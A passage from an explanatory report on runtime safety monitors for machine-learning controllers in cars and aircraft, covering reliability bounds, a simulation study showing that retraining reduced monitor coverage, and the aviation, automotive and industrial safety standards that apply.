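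Shared causes of failure are usually a greater concern than the monitor's code. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for them and suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value, taken from limits used by British nuclear assessors. In the example above, this raises the total from 1 in 10 million to slightly more than 1 in 100,000. Cutting the chance that the monitor is imperfect from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would barely change that total, so the effort would be better spent finding flaws the two components share.

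False alarms need a separate calculation because the monitor alone causes them. If a false alarm is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the chance of the monitor having an imperfection that causes one may have to be as low as 1 in a million. Thorough testing can relax this requirement by showing that false alarms would be rare even if the monitor were imperfect. Flight 903, where the monitor did harm by acting, shows why false alarms need separate treatment from failures to act.

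### How retraining changes a monitor's usefulness

Engineers often estimate a monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous situations in which it prevents an accident, and assume that coverage stays the same after they retrain the network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this assumption in a driving simulator. They saved a learned controller at five stages of training and paired each version with the same monitor, which used lidar and fixed rules to trigger emergency braking.

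Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed every crash and let the monitor brake in the last two seconds. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

| Traffic and controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal, version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
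| Twice as many vehicles, version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles, version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles, the later version crashed 26% less often without the monitor but 18% more often with it. Training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented, so the monitor could prevent a smaller share of those that remained. Averaged over four levels of traffic, the crash rate with the monitor was 0.174 per kilometre, whereas an engineer who reused the old coverage figure would have predicted 0.107.

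The simulated car was far worse than any real product, and all five versions came from one training run. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. They conclude that engineers should test the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes.

Littlewood and Rushby's bound avoids this problem because it does not use coverage. After retraining, an engineer only has to measure the controller's failure rate again. But the bound applies only to a monitor that may be perfect, which excludes the lidar monitor because it failed to prevent at least a quarter of the crashes in most of the tests. Fixed limits on the control action also remain valid after retraining. A 12-degree steering cap holds for every version of the network, although a new version may spend more time at the cap.

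### What aviation rules accept

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers this kind of architecture. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to verifying a complex function during design. The protective components must then meet the assurance level that the aircraft's safety assessment requires, according to the scope reproduced by the AI Standards Hub. The 2021 edition of the standard was still in ASTM's 2026 collection. It describes an accepted way to build such a system, but a manufacturer still has to convince the aviation authority that the monitor covers the relevant failures.

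DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, assigns software a level from A to E according to how serious a failure would be. At the highest levels, developers have to trace every requirement to code and tests. This process suits a non-learned monitor but not a trained network, because no individual weight in the network corresponds to a requirement.

Under DO-178C, a sufficiently independent monitor can also reduce the level required of the function it monitors. Littlewood and Rushby cite related aircraft guidance under which a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor can meet a Level A requirement. But the monitored function must still meet the level assigned to its loss. In the landing system that Paul and colleagues examined, losing the steering data is itself catastrophic, so a monitor that only switches the network off would not lower the level required of the network.

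European rules for machine learning are not yet final. According to its consultation page, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, to set detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. In a paper for a regulators' meeting in September 2026, EASA (2026) still listed NPA 2025-07 alongside a proposed third issue of its guidance on machine learning.

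EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* bases the rulemaking on the second issue of that guidance, which lists monitoring a network's output and switching to a conventional backup among the ways to reduce remaining risk. Developers who use a monitor still need evidence about how they trained and tested the network, which makes this approach stricter than F3269's.

The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out principles but no acceptance criteria for monitors. It distinguishes networks that stop learning before entering service from those that keep learning. The distinction matters for monitors because a network that keeps learning could reduce a monitor's coverage after approval.

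### Cars and industrial machines

The automotive standard ISO 26262 lets designers divide a safety requirement between sufficiently independent components. A conventional monitor can take on the full requirement while the main function meets only ordinary quality standards. The designer must show that no single fault can make both fail, which is difficult if they share a camera. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without any component breaking, for example when low sun blinds a camera. A monitor that works as specified can still fail to meet this standard. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles and builds on both standards.

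For industrial machines, the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in any but the least critical safety functions. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes ways to use AI near safety functions, including a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within safe limits and a switch to a conventional backup. The report sets no requirements, so a manufacturer that relies on such a supervisor must still show that the supervisor meets IEC 61508.
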